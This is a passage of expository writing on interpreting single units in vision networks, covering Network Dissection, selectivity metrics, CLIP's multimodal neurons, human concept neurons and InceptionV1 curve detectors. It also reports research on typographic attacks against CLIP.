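Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the selectivity of units by asking people. They trained a network with AlexNet's design on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The labels named the scene but none of the objects in it. For each unit, they collected the 60 images with the highest activations and cut out the region of each image that activated the unit.

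They located these regions by placing a small random patch over each image at about 5,000 positions and noting where the activation changed most. The regions were much smaller than the network's design allows. Units in the last convolutional stage can receive input from an area 195 pixels wide, but the area that most affected their activation averaged 72 pixels.

Online workers then named the theme of the 60 regions and marked those that did not fit. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues accepted the theme if at least three quarters of the regions fitted. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage, 15 seemed to detect buildings, nine people, and six lamps, each a different type. Another 115 did not detect objects. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). This suggests that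 the network developed object units because they helped with the task.

Asking people is slow, however, and newer networks have many more units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They first merged several existing collections of images into one dataset, Broden, in which people had marked where 1,197 concepts appear. These include objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, though those for textures and scenes cover the whole image, and a program added the names of colours. The procedure for each unit is as follows:

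1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Set a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the labelled pixels of every concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU).
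5. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest score, as long as the score exceeds 0.04.

The score is the number of pixels that lie in both the mask and the concept, divided by the number that lie in at least one of them, with both counts taken over the whole dataset:

IoU = |mask ∩ concept| / |mask ∪ concept|

A perfect match scores 1. Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000,000 pixels, lamps cover 400,000, and the two overlap on 100,000. The union is 1,300,000 pixels, so the score is 100,000 / 1,300,000, or about 0.077. This unit would easily count as a lamp detector, although 90% of its mask lies outside lamps and it misses three quarters of the lamp pixels. "Detector" therefore means much less here than in ordinary speech. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order in which networks rank.

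The fixed threshold also favours concepts of a certain size. Two areas can never have an IoU higher than the smaller area divided by the larger one. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, a concept that covers 0.01% can score at most 0.02, so no unit could count as its detector, however well the unit responded to it. A concept that covers a fifth of all pixels can't pass either. (The exact limits vary, because the calculation leaves out images with no labels of the relevant type.)

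Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels by showing people 15 highlighted image regions per unit and asking whether the label described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones. The method is thus better at naming objects than at naming the simple patterns that early units detect.

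### Counts by layer and by network

Network Dissection and the human labels behind it supply something missing from the pictures of InceptionV1 in the previous section, namely how many units in each layer fit the story of increasing complexity. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted people's descriptions of the units in the scene-trained AlexNet by type:

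| Layer | Units | Colour | Texture | Object | Part, material or scene | No valid description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 39 |
| 2 | 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 6 | 130 |
| 3 | 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 30 | 137 |
| 4 | 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 40 | 126 |
| 5 | 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 45 | 62 |

The share of units with object descriptions rises from 2% in the first layer to 45% in the fifth, while the share with colour descriptions falls from 38% to 5%. But the layers overlap a great deal, and there is no separate stage for parts. Part units first appear in the third layer, which already has 109 object units, and no layer has more than 17 of them. In every layer, between a quarter and a half of the units have no description that people accepted.

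To compare networks, Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts had at least one detector in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou, Bau and colleagues later placed DenseNet between ResNet and VGG. Networks trained to classify scenes had more detectors than those trained to classify objects, perhaps because scenes contain many objects that help to identify them. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that one scene-trained VGG, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer, had detectors there for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

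The ranking depends partly on layer size, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept, so it doesn't measure how clearly a typical unit represents something. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of units, VGG came first instead of ResNet. Bau and colleagues also widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. The wider network detected many more concepts but classified scenes with almost the same accuracy. Further widening, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

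The training task had a large effect on which detectors a network learned. Networks that learned from unlabelled pictures, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles or predicting sounds, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, which is unsurprising since its input had no colour. However, good performance doesn't require units that match concepts. An AlexNet with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, was slightly more accurate than the standard version but had far fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues reached the same conclusion by mixing a layer's units mathematically, which removed most of the detectors but no information.

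All these counts depend on Broden's list of concepts. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit that detects something recognisable but unlisted will get a low score. The method may also label it with an overlapping concept from the list. People described one fourth-layer unit as detecting windows, but the method labelled it "chequered". Another unit, in GoogLeNet, responded to both horses and dogs, but the method gives each unit only its best-scoring label. The number of detectors can therefore be lower than the number of meaningful units, because some meaningful units have no entry on the list, or higher, because some detectors pass with a weak or partial match.

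### Precision, recall and the class selectivity index

IoU compares areas of pixels. Most other selectivity metrics treat the whole image as one item and measure how well a unit's activation separates one class from the rest. For a given class A and activation threshold, a researcher can measure how many of the images above the threshold belong to A, and how many of the images in A produce activations above the threshold.

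precision = (A images above the threshold) / (all images above the threshold)

recall = (A images above the threshold) / (all A images)

The rule that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used is a form of precision, with the threshold set just below the 60th-highest image. Suppose that a test set has 50,000 images, of which 50 show A, and that the 20 images with the highest activations all show A. A lower threshold lets through 45 of the 50, but also 450 other images:

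| Threshold | A images above it | Other images above it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the top 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Lower | 45 | 450 | 9% | 90% |

Both rows describe the same unit. Someone who looked only at its top 20 images would call it a perfect detector, but it misses most of the class at that threshold and is usually wrong at the lower one.

Informedness is recall plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is the share of other images that stay below the threshold. At the lower threshold, 49,500 of the 49,950 other images stay below it, so specificity is 99.1%. Informedness is therefore 0.90 + 0.991 − 1 = 0.89, close to its maximum of 1, even though precision is only 9%. Precision falls as the class gets rarer, whereas informedness does not depend on how rare the class is.

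The class selectivity index avoids thresholds by comparing average activations:

selectivity = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

where μ_A is the unit's mean activation for images of A and μ_other its mean for all other images. For activations that are never negative, the index is 1 if only images of A activate the unit, and 0 if the two means are equal. It has odd consequences, which *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* illustrates with invented data. If a single image of A activates the unit and nothing else does, the index is 1, although the unit ignores almost the whole class. Conversely, suppose the activation is 0.9 for every image of A and 0.8 for every other image. A threshold of 0.85 would separate them perfectly, but the index is only 0.1/1.7, or 0.06.

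The choice of measure also affects how general the best label appears to be. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) considers a unit that responds only to dogs and cats. Every image that activates it shows an animal, so "animal" has a precision of 100%. Every dog activates it, so "dog" has a recall of 100%. (The paper swaps the two terms because it scores the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.) Precision alone therefore can't rule out labels that are too broad, nor can recall alone rule out those that are too narrow. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1, because it matches the unit's behaviour exactly.

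### Are they object detectors at all?

Ella Gale and colleagues, whose study supplied the monarch butterfly example in the first section, applied several of these measures to the same units. They recorded activations in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet for all 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. None of the about 5,200 units in their sample was a "grandmother cell", a unit that responds more strongly to every image of one class than to any image outside that class.

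Many units looked highly selective by some measures. Among the 2,239 units examined in the last hidden layer, 1,487 had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top images. One unit had an index of 0.94 and a precision of 0.11. The index also did not identify a single preferred class. Another unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

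The clearest case is a unit in the sixth layer for which 59 of the 60 most activating images show monarch butterflies. It is an excellent monarch detector by the rule that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used. But the full set of photographs includes 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 contain only 5% of them. The others are spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 do not activate the unit at all. A stricter test measures the share of a class's images that activate a unit more than every image outside the class does. No unit did well on this test, and the best score was 8%, for another monarch unit.

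This is the main danger of relying on top-activating images. The sixty photographs are less than one in ten thousand of the 721,536 images, and they come from the extreme end of the unit's range. They don't show how many monarchs the unit misses or what else activates it moderately. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found the same problem with a weighted mixture of units. Its top images consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. A display that also included images from the middle of the range would have shown the difference.

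Gale and colleagues also tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed buses. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet's categories, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most, although its average activation was about three times as high for buses as for other photographs (72.5 against 22.8). The best bus unit in a VGG trained on scenes had 53 buses among its top 100 images.

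This comparison is a little unfair to Network Dissection, which measures where in an image a unit is active, not whether its activity matches the label of the whole photograph. ImageNet also gives each photograph a single label, so a picture labelled "traffic light" counts as an error even if it contains a bus. But unlabelled buses seem unlikely to account for all of the GoogLeNet unit's top 100 images.

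Optimised images also left the selectivity of many units unclear. Gale and colleagues generated 100 images for each of about 3,300 units and asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of participants said yes for 59% of the units in the output layer, but for only 4% in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the layer after it. Even then, the object people named often differed from the class that excited the unit. For one unit, everyone saw dogs and the photograph that excited it most showed a retriever, but its class according to the class selectivity index was computer monitors. Images for the other units may still have shared a colour, shape or texture, because participants were told to answer no if that was all the images had in common.

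Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not have object detectors in their hidden layers, though they grant that this partly depends on how "object detector" is defined. The definition could require a unit to separate images of the class perfectly from all others, or it could require only a threshold at which the unit responds to most images of the class and those images outnumber the false alarms. Neither threshold in the worked example above meets even the weaker requirement.

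The figure of over 99% false alarms in the first section is for the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, and it seems slightly too high. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the photographs without a monarch, or about 65,000, can exceed the unit's threshold. Up to 1,241 photographs with a monarch also exceed it, so the share of false alarms can't be higher than about 98%. Even that share mostly reflects the rarity of monarchs, since the unit is above its threshold for at least 91% of photographs with a monarch and below it for at least 91% of those without.

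A unit can therefore be useful to a network without being a detector. Gale and colleagues accept that the sixth-layer unit responds to some feature more common in monarchs than in other classes. Similarly, buses appeared in only 0.3% of the photographs but were about 177 times as common among the top images of the bus unit with a precision of 53%.

Later layers can combine several such clues. Suppose the network has a second unit as good as the one in the worked example, and the two units' errors are independent. Both would exceed their thresholds for about 40 of the 50 images of A, but for only about 4 of the 49,950 others. Requiring both to be active raises precision from 9% to 91%. In real networks, the errors of different units are unlikely to be fully independent, so the gain would be smaller, but later layers can also combine many more than two units.

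López-Rubio gives a philosophical version of this view in *Throwing light on black boxes*, defining a unit's category as the set of images that raise its activation above some threshold. He notes that several units usually cover slightly different versions of the same category. A typical chair would activate nearly all the chair units, and a borderline case only some of them. This fits the six lamp units that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found. But under this definition every unit perfectly detects its own category, whatever that category contains. Whether "chair" is a good name for the category still depends on how many chairs the unit misses and how many other things activate it.

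## Units in CLIP that respond to photographs, drawings and words

The networks in the previous sections learned from photographs, with or without category labels. CLIP learned from pictures and their captions, and some of its units respond to photographs of a thing, drawings of it and its written name. These units are the basis for the strongest claim that single units can represent abstract concepts, and some commentators have taken them as a step toward general intelligence.

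### Learning from captions

CLIP's image network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its text network turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training takes a batch of pictures and captions from the internet and computes the similarity *s* of every picture to every caption. It then adjusts both networks so that each picture is more similar to its own caption than to the others. For picture *i*, the probability that CLIP gives to caption *j* is

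*p*(*j* | *i*) = e^{*s*ᵢⱼ/τ} / Σₖ e^{*s*ᵢₖ/τ}

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. If *s*/τ is 3 for the right caption and 1 and 0 for two wrong ones, the right caption gets 20.1/23.8, or 84%. Training pushes this figure up, and does the same for each caption's choice among the pictures.

CLIP has no fixed list of categories. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one that CLIP scores as most similar to the picture.

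Training on captions favours different features than training on labels does. A film still, a comic and a photograph of a toy may all have "Spider-Man" in their captions, so it helps if the image network represents them with some shared features. Many pictures also contain writing that the caption repeats, so recognising written words helps the network match pictures to captions.

### How to look at a unit with many sides

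In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied the image networks of several CLIP models, mainly the medium-sized RN50-x4. They concentrated on its last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 units. When they report that a unit responds to a word, they mean that it responds to a picture of the word, without any involvement of the text network.

For each unit they collected the top-activating images from a dataset, and the English words that activated it most when written out as images. They also optimised images. To keep the different things a unit responds to from blending together, they developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the search towards a theme such as faces, text, logos, architecture or nature:

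maximise *f*(*g*(*x*)) + *w*ᵀ(*g*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(*x*)))

Here *g*(*x*) is the list of activations in an earlier layer, and *f* computes the unit's activation from them. The weights *w* come from a simple classifier trained on those earlier activations to tell images of the theme from ordinary photographs. The gradient ∇*f* gives the effect of each earlier activation on the unit, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item to estimate how much each earlier activation contributes to the unit.

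The second term therefore rewards face-like features only if they affect the unit. If an earlier channel detects eyes and has an activation of 3, but changing that activation has no effect on the unit, the channel adds nothing to the second term. With the simpler term *w*ᵀ*g*(*x*), the search would still have drawn eyes, and Goh and colleagues found that this version gave much worse images.

Because the researcher chooses the theme, a face in a face-themed image is not evidence that the unit prefers faces to other things. The face's identity or expression is the informative part.

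Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 units from the layer. They judged 38 interpretable and nine polysemantic, and could make no sense of the other three.

### The Spider-Man unit and the Donald Trump unit

Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man unit, number 244, by looking through top-activating images. The article compares it with a neuron from a human brain and with a person detector in InceptionV1:

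| | "Halle Berry" neuron | CLIP unit 244 | InceptionV1 unit 483 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, also in costume | Spider-Man in costume, spiders | People's faces |
| Drawings | Sketches of her | Comics, spider-themed icons | No significant response |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | No significant response |

Unit 244 also responds to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics, so "Spider-Man" is a convenient name for a broader category that includes real spiders. A spider doesn't look much like a man in a red and blue suit, but the two share the word "spider" and a motif.

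Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images by hand to find out what else activates a unit, though not for this one. The most detailed results are for a unit that responds to Donald Trump. The researchers divided its range of activations into equal intervals, from the most negative to the highest, and selected the same number of images from each. They had to check millions of images to fill the extreme intervals. Cammarata sorted about 650 of the selected images into categories without seeing their activations.

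The article measures activations in standard deviations from zero. More than 90% of the images that activated the unit above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The unit responds strongly to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to his political symbols, such as "Make America Great Again" hats. It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The images with the most negative activations included rappers, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags.

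Only a few of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the researchers took the top ten results of an image search for each, without checking the activations first. These images reliably gave values about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. (The negative values are sums from before the step that turns negative numbers into zero. The rest of the network receives the same zero for a rainbow flag as for any other picture that fails to excite the unit.)

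Goh and colleagues point out that charts of this kind show precision but not recall. If some pictures of Trump hardly activate the unit, they are hard to find among the enormous number of pictures with activations near zero. A second test partly fills this gap. The researchers searched for photographs of various public figures "giving a speech at a microphone", which kept the setting similar while the person changed. The unit responded most strongly to Trump, and its response to the others roughly followed how closely people associate them with him. But clear photographs of a face are the easy cases, so this test gives little evidence of how many harder ones the unit misses.

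A unit for East Africa shows why it is useful to examine medium activations as well as the highest ones. Flags, country names and other national symbols activated it most strongly, but its medium activations, which were much more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people pictured.

### The "Halle Berry" neuron

The human neuron in the table comes from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). The researchers recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures. In the first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each thing that had produced a response.

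Of the 993 recordings, 343 came from single neurons, and each of the others came from several neighbouring neurons that the electrodes could not separate. Of all the recordings, 132 showed a response to at least one picture, and 51 of those showed a consistent response to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. Eight of the 132 showed a response both to pictures of a person or thing and to its written name, but not to other names.

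The Halle Berry neuron, recorded in a human patient, responded to photographs of the actress, a drawing of her and the letters of her name. It also responded to photographs of her dressed as Catwoman but not to other images of Catwoman, which rules out the costume as the cause. In another recording, neurons responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The response to the temple may have depended on the patient's belief, or whatever resemblance misled the patient may have been enough to activate the neurons.

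Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think these were "grandmother cells", with one neuron for each concept. Some of the neurons responded to two different people, and the researchers had tested only a tiny part of what the patients might recognise. They also found pictures that activated neurons within short sessions, which would be surprising if each neuron responded to only one thing. Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008) argued in *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* that the code is sparse, meaning that each thing activates a small share of the neurons. If only one of the roughly one billion neurons in the region stood for Halle Berry, electrodes that record a few dozen at a time would almost certainly have missed it.

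In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated from 1,425 recordings that a neuron responds to about 0.54% of things. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, so each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. At that rate, a typical picture would activate about five million neurons.

Such a neuron would still look extremely selective in an experiment with 88 pictures, the average in these sessions. It would have a 62% chance (0.9946⁸⁸) of responding to none of them, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one, and an 8% chance of responding to two or more. So nearly four in five of the neurons that respond at all would respond to a single picture, and each would seem to stand for one thing. The "Jennifer Aniston" neuron from the 2005 recordings by Quian Quiroga and colleagues may be an example. It responded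 to all seven pictures of her alone and to none of the 80 others, but the next day it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers argues that grandmother cell theory requires dedicated units only for things a person can identify. For someone who can't tell tulips apart, the theory requires only a unit for tulips in general.

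Neurons that respond to the name as well as the picture are also less common than the famous examples suggest. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep reflects contents, not sequence of events* reports 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture, and only 86 of them also responded to the written name.

### Whether CLIP's units are grandmother cells

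The argument from small samples is much weaker for CLIP. Among a million images, a unit that responded to 0.54% of them would be active for 5,400, and a researcher could look at them all. When Goh and colleagues looked beyond the strongest responses, they found that units also responded to related subjects, such as Pence for the Trump unit. The human neurons may well do the same. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites earlier recordings of a neuron that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, but also more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

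CLIP can recognise far more people and things than the layer has units, so most of them can't have their own unit. Goh and colleagues report that the vast majority of people the models recognise don't have one, and Trump was the only person whose unit they found in every CLIP model. OpenAI added in its announcement of the work that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, although the researchers never found a San Francisco unit. CLIP also seems to represent emotions by combining units. For instance, "jealous" corresponds to a unit for success plus one for grumpiness.

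CLIP has a nearly local code for a few prominent subjects and a distributed one for most others. Goh and colleagues avoid calling the units grandmother neurons and compare them to the topic features of language models, which are active for words that tend to occur together.

The evidence still has a selection problem, though a different one from Quian Quiroga's. The units in the article are well known because their images had a striking theme, and the researchers labelled the full range of activations for only a handful. The sample of 50 units is a better guide to the rest of the layer, but "interpretable" is a looser standard than responding to one person in photographs, drawings and writing.

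### Describing monkey neurons in words

A small sample of pictures can also hide a neuron's selectivity, because it may not include what the neuron prefers. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, avoided this problem by using "digital twins", networks that learned to predict the responses of individual neurons in macaque monkeys. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first stage of the visual cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate stage. They ran 1.2 million photographs through each twin, far more than any monkey could look at.

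For each neuron, a language model wrote detailed captions for the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and summarised what they had in common. An image generator then made new pictures from the summary, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them. The summaries for V1 mentioned edges, their orientation and how fine the detail was. Those for V4 combined shape, colour and texture, such as a round, glossy, eye-like form.

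In both V4 and V1, the best new picture drew a response above the 95th percentile of responses to photographs for 96% of neurons. A program had first searched for the best position, size and rotation of each picture. With the same search, random photographs reached that level for only 9% of V4 neurons and 8% of V1 neurons, so the descriptions clearly captured something about what the neurons respond to.

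But the 95th percentile is a modest target, since 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs exceed it. The test shows that pictures matching the description excite the neuron, but it doesn't rule out that other pictures do too. Lad and colleagues also kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well (84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4), and they did not show the new pictures to the monkeys.

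These results support the view that single neurons often respond to something people can describe, but they don't show a monkey neuron that responds to the same concept in photographs, drawings and words, as CLIP's Spider-Man unit does. The descriptions are about appearance, partly because the language model was told to use concrete visual terms instead of categories. For example, it had to describe an "eye" as a dark, glossy sphere with a bright highlight.

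### An apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP's ability to read causes a peculiar kind of error. When Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, the model classified it as an iPod. They then tested such typographic attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by writing a short text in eight places on each. The text covered only about 7 or 8% of the pixels. The following table shows how often it changed the answer to the intended category, for a classifier trained on CLIP's activations:

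| Text | Intended category | Success |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The researchers found three of these attacks, all except the shark, by looking for units that respond to particular kinds of text. One unit, for example, responds to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign.

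One could take this as evidence that the unit represents an idea. Cats are linked to "meow" and piggy banks to dollar signs, so the connection goes beyond pairing an object with its name. The waste-container unit responds to "trash", "waste" and "garbage", which look quite different. A unit for positive feelings responds to "thank you" in English, French, German and Spanish. Pictures of words with similar meanings also tend to produce similar activations across the layer as a whole.

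On the other reading, the unit has learned to link certain appearances with certain strings of letters because they occur with the same captions. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that the confusion between written words and objects arises because products and signs often carry the name of the thing beside them. On this reading, the word "trash" and a bin are both visible signs of the same topic, and the unit adds up the evidence for that topic without representing what a bin is. This fits some odd combinations well, such as a unit that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their spelling.

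Later experiments tested the output of CLIP's image network, not its single units. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, put each of 150 words on each of 274 pictures. Some words were general, like "animal", and some specific, like "dog". They measured how often the word changed CLIP's answer:

| | General answers | Specific answers |
|---|---|---|
| General word on picture | 93% | 41% |
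| Specific word on picture | 28% | 74% |

In the 41% and 28% conditions, the written word was not among the possible answers. Some of the new answers were still related to it, which suggests that CLIP had matched its meaning and not just its spelling. However, words close in meaning to the picture were no more likely to change the answer than unrelated words, whereas in people related words interfere more. Adding the word "animal" affected pictures of animals no differently from other pictures. Lemesle and colleagues conclude that the image network does not use a shared representation for words and pictures.

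CLIP's image network represents photographs and written words in ways that have something in common. Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether it could match photographs of scenes with pictures of the words for them, without using the text network. It matched 15.6% of photographs to the right word out of 365, compared with 0.3% by chance. Matching photographs to ordinary text labels works much better (37%).

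Materzyńska and colleagues also found that CLIP can recognise written text even when it has no meaning. Shown pictures of random letter strings, it picked the right string out of 20,000 for 62% of them. They then trained a projection to remove this ability by keeping some directions of CLIP's output and discarding others. Success at matching pictures of real words to their text fell from 76% to 1%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57% to 50%. On photographs with a misleading word added, accuracy rose from 33% to 41%.

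A layer can distinguish pictures from written words even when some of its units respond to both. Suppose one unit is active for pictures of spiders and for the word "spider", and another only for the word. A photograph of a spider gives the activations 1 and 0, and the written word gives 1 and 1. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 1 for the photograph and 0 for the word, so the layer has a direction that responds only to the animal.

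The apple example therefore doesn't settle what a unit represents. The Halle Berry neuron also responds to her name without a face, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues suspected that such responses arise from seeing pictures and words associated with the same person. During the recordings, the patients pressed a key to indicate whether each picture contained a human face, and they were right nearly every time. The neuron's response to the name did not lead them to mistake it for a face, presumably because other neurons distinguished the two. CLIP's image network also encodes the difference between a written word and a picture of what it names, but the classification makes poor use of it.

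## Designed stimuli, weights and the removal of units

Optimised images and top-activating photographs suggest what a unit detects. Researchers can test this by drawing images that differ in only one respect, reading the weights that lead into the unit, or switching the unit off to see what the network can no longer do. The fullest example of the first two approaches is a study of ten units in InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves.

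### Ten units for curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study curve-detecting units in layer mixed3b, partly because curves are an intermediate case between edges and ears or faces. Almost everyone accepts that first-layer units detect edges, but many researchers doubt that later units detect ears or faces. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is only a few layers from the pixels.

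Each of the ten units seemed to prefer curves at a particular angle. Cammarata and colleagues split this guess into four claims: the curve itself causes the activation, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; each unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; no unit also responds to something unrelated; and together the units cover every angle.

Optimised images supported the first claim because they showed curves even when a diversity term rewarded other content. But many of the photographs that most excited unit 379, the unit the researchers studied in most detail, showed clocks. To find out which part of a photograph excited the unit, they multiplied the activation of each unit in the previous layer by its weight into unit 379, which gave the values that unit 379 adds up. They then optimised an image to depict the largest of these values, and it showed the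 curved outlines in the photograph.

They also looked beyond the highest activations. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images from across the range into four groups without seeing their activations, the same procedure he later used for CLIP's Trump unit. His labels separated fairly cleanly by activation, and the images followed this pattern:

| Sum before negative values become zero | Typical images |
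|---|---|
| High | Curves like the one in the optimised image |
| Slightly positive | Curves that are too flat, broken or slightly turned |
| Near zero | Straight lines, no arcs, or curves turned by about 45 degrees |
| Strongly negative | Curves turned by more than 45 degrees |

However, high activations are very rare. Unit 379 is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. As a result, most of the images that count as curves seem to fall in the range where the unit is weakly active or silent. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, and for the same reason they did not calculate precision and recall.

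Cammarata and his colleagues multiplied each activation by how often it occurs. If one image in 100 produces an activation of 50 and ten in 100 produce an activation of 5, each group contributes 0.5 to the unit's average. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of unit 379's output. The rest comes from images in which Cammarata saw no suitable curve. He may have missed some, because he began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. Pictures of the unit's inputs did show faint curves in many of these images. But this check is partly circular, because the inputs come mostly from units that detect short curves and lines. A picture of those inputs will tend to contain curves and lines whether or not a person would see any in the photograph.

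### Drawing the stimuli

Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem because the researcher knows the angle and radius of each one. Cammarata and colleagues varied both and recorded the activation for every combination. Some of these simple drawings raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs.

The results can be plotted as tuning curves. As *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, an article about another family of InceptionV1 units, explains, a tuning curve shows how a unit's response changes with one property of the stimulus. For each curve unit, the response to angle forms a single bump around the preferred angle. Where one unit's response falls, its neighbour's rises. The researchers found the same pattern when they rotated photographs that excited the units. The ten bumps leave two sizeable gaps, which other units that respond to curves at two angles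 help to fill. (*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) repeated the test on features from a sparse autoencoder and found curve detectors for angles in the gaps.)

Cammarata and colleagues also used drawings to test whether the units respond to curves or to any shape that has a line at the right angle. They drew corners made of two straight lines. A unit responded when either line matched part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner came closest to that curve. They then rounded the corner in stages until it became an arc, and the strongest response grew with each stage. Straight edges also excited the units somewhat, but only within a narrow band of angles, as expected of a curve detector that tolerates large radii, since a straight line is a curve with an infinite radius.

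Colour and brightness made little difference. But barely visible changes in the angle or radius of a drawn curve could alter the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that photographs had not shown. The units also respond slightly more strongly to curves with short lines at right angles to them, possibly because wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, but there is no settled explanation. "Curve detector" is therefore a very good but incomplete description of these units.

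Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) reached a similar result in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. They tested single units of a classifier with the methods electrophysiologists use to study brain cells. Many of the units were selective for the curvature of a shape's boundary, wherever the shape appeared.

### Reading the weights and writing new ones

A unit's weights are a different kind of evidence, because they show how the unit produces its response. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the connections between the curve units and simpler curve units in the layer before. Each connection is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two units prefer the same angle, the large positive weights lie along a curve, with small or negative weights around them. The weights along the curve are negative when the units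 prefer opposite angles.

Suppose the curve passes through five positions of the grid, each with a weight of +1 for short curves at the matching angle and −1 for short curves at the opposite angle. The preferred curve matches at all five positions and scores 5. A shape that contains only two of the pieces scores 2, and the opposite curve scores −5. The actual weights are less tidy, but this is the basic method. The grids rotate with each unit's preferred angle, so the ten units are nearly copies of one design. In the next layer, the curve units feed into units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect if the network uses them to detect curves.

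If this account is right, it should be possible to build a curve detector without any training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built one in *Curve Circuits*. Olah (2020) reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of the work, there were around 50,000 weights, and the person who set them did not look at the original network. The artificial units' responses to drawn curves approximated those of the trained units over a range of angles and radii.

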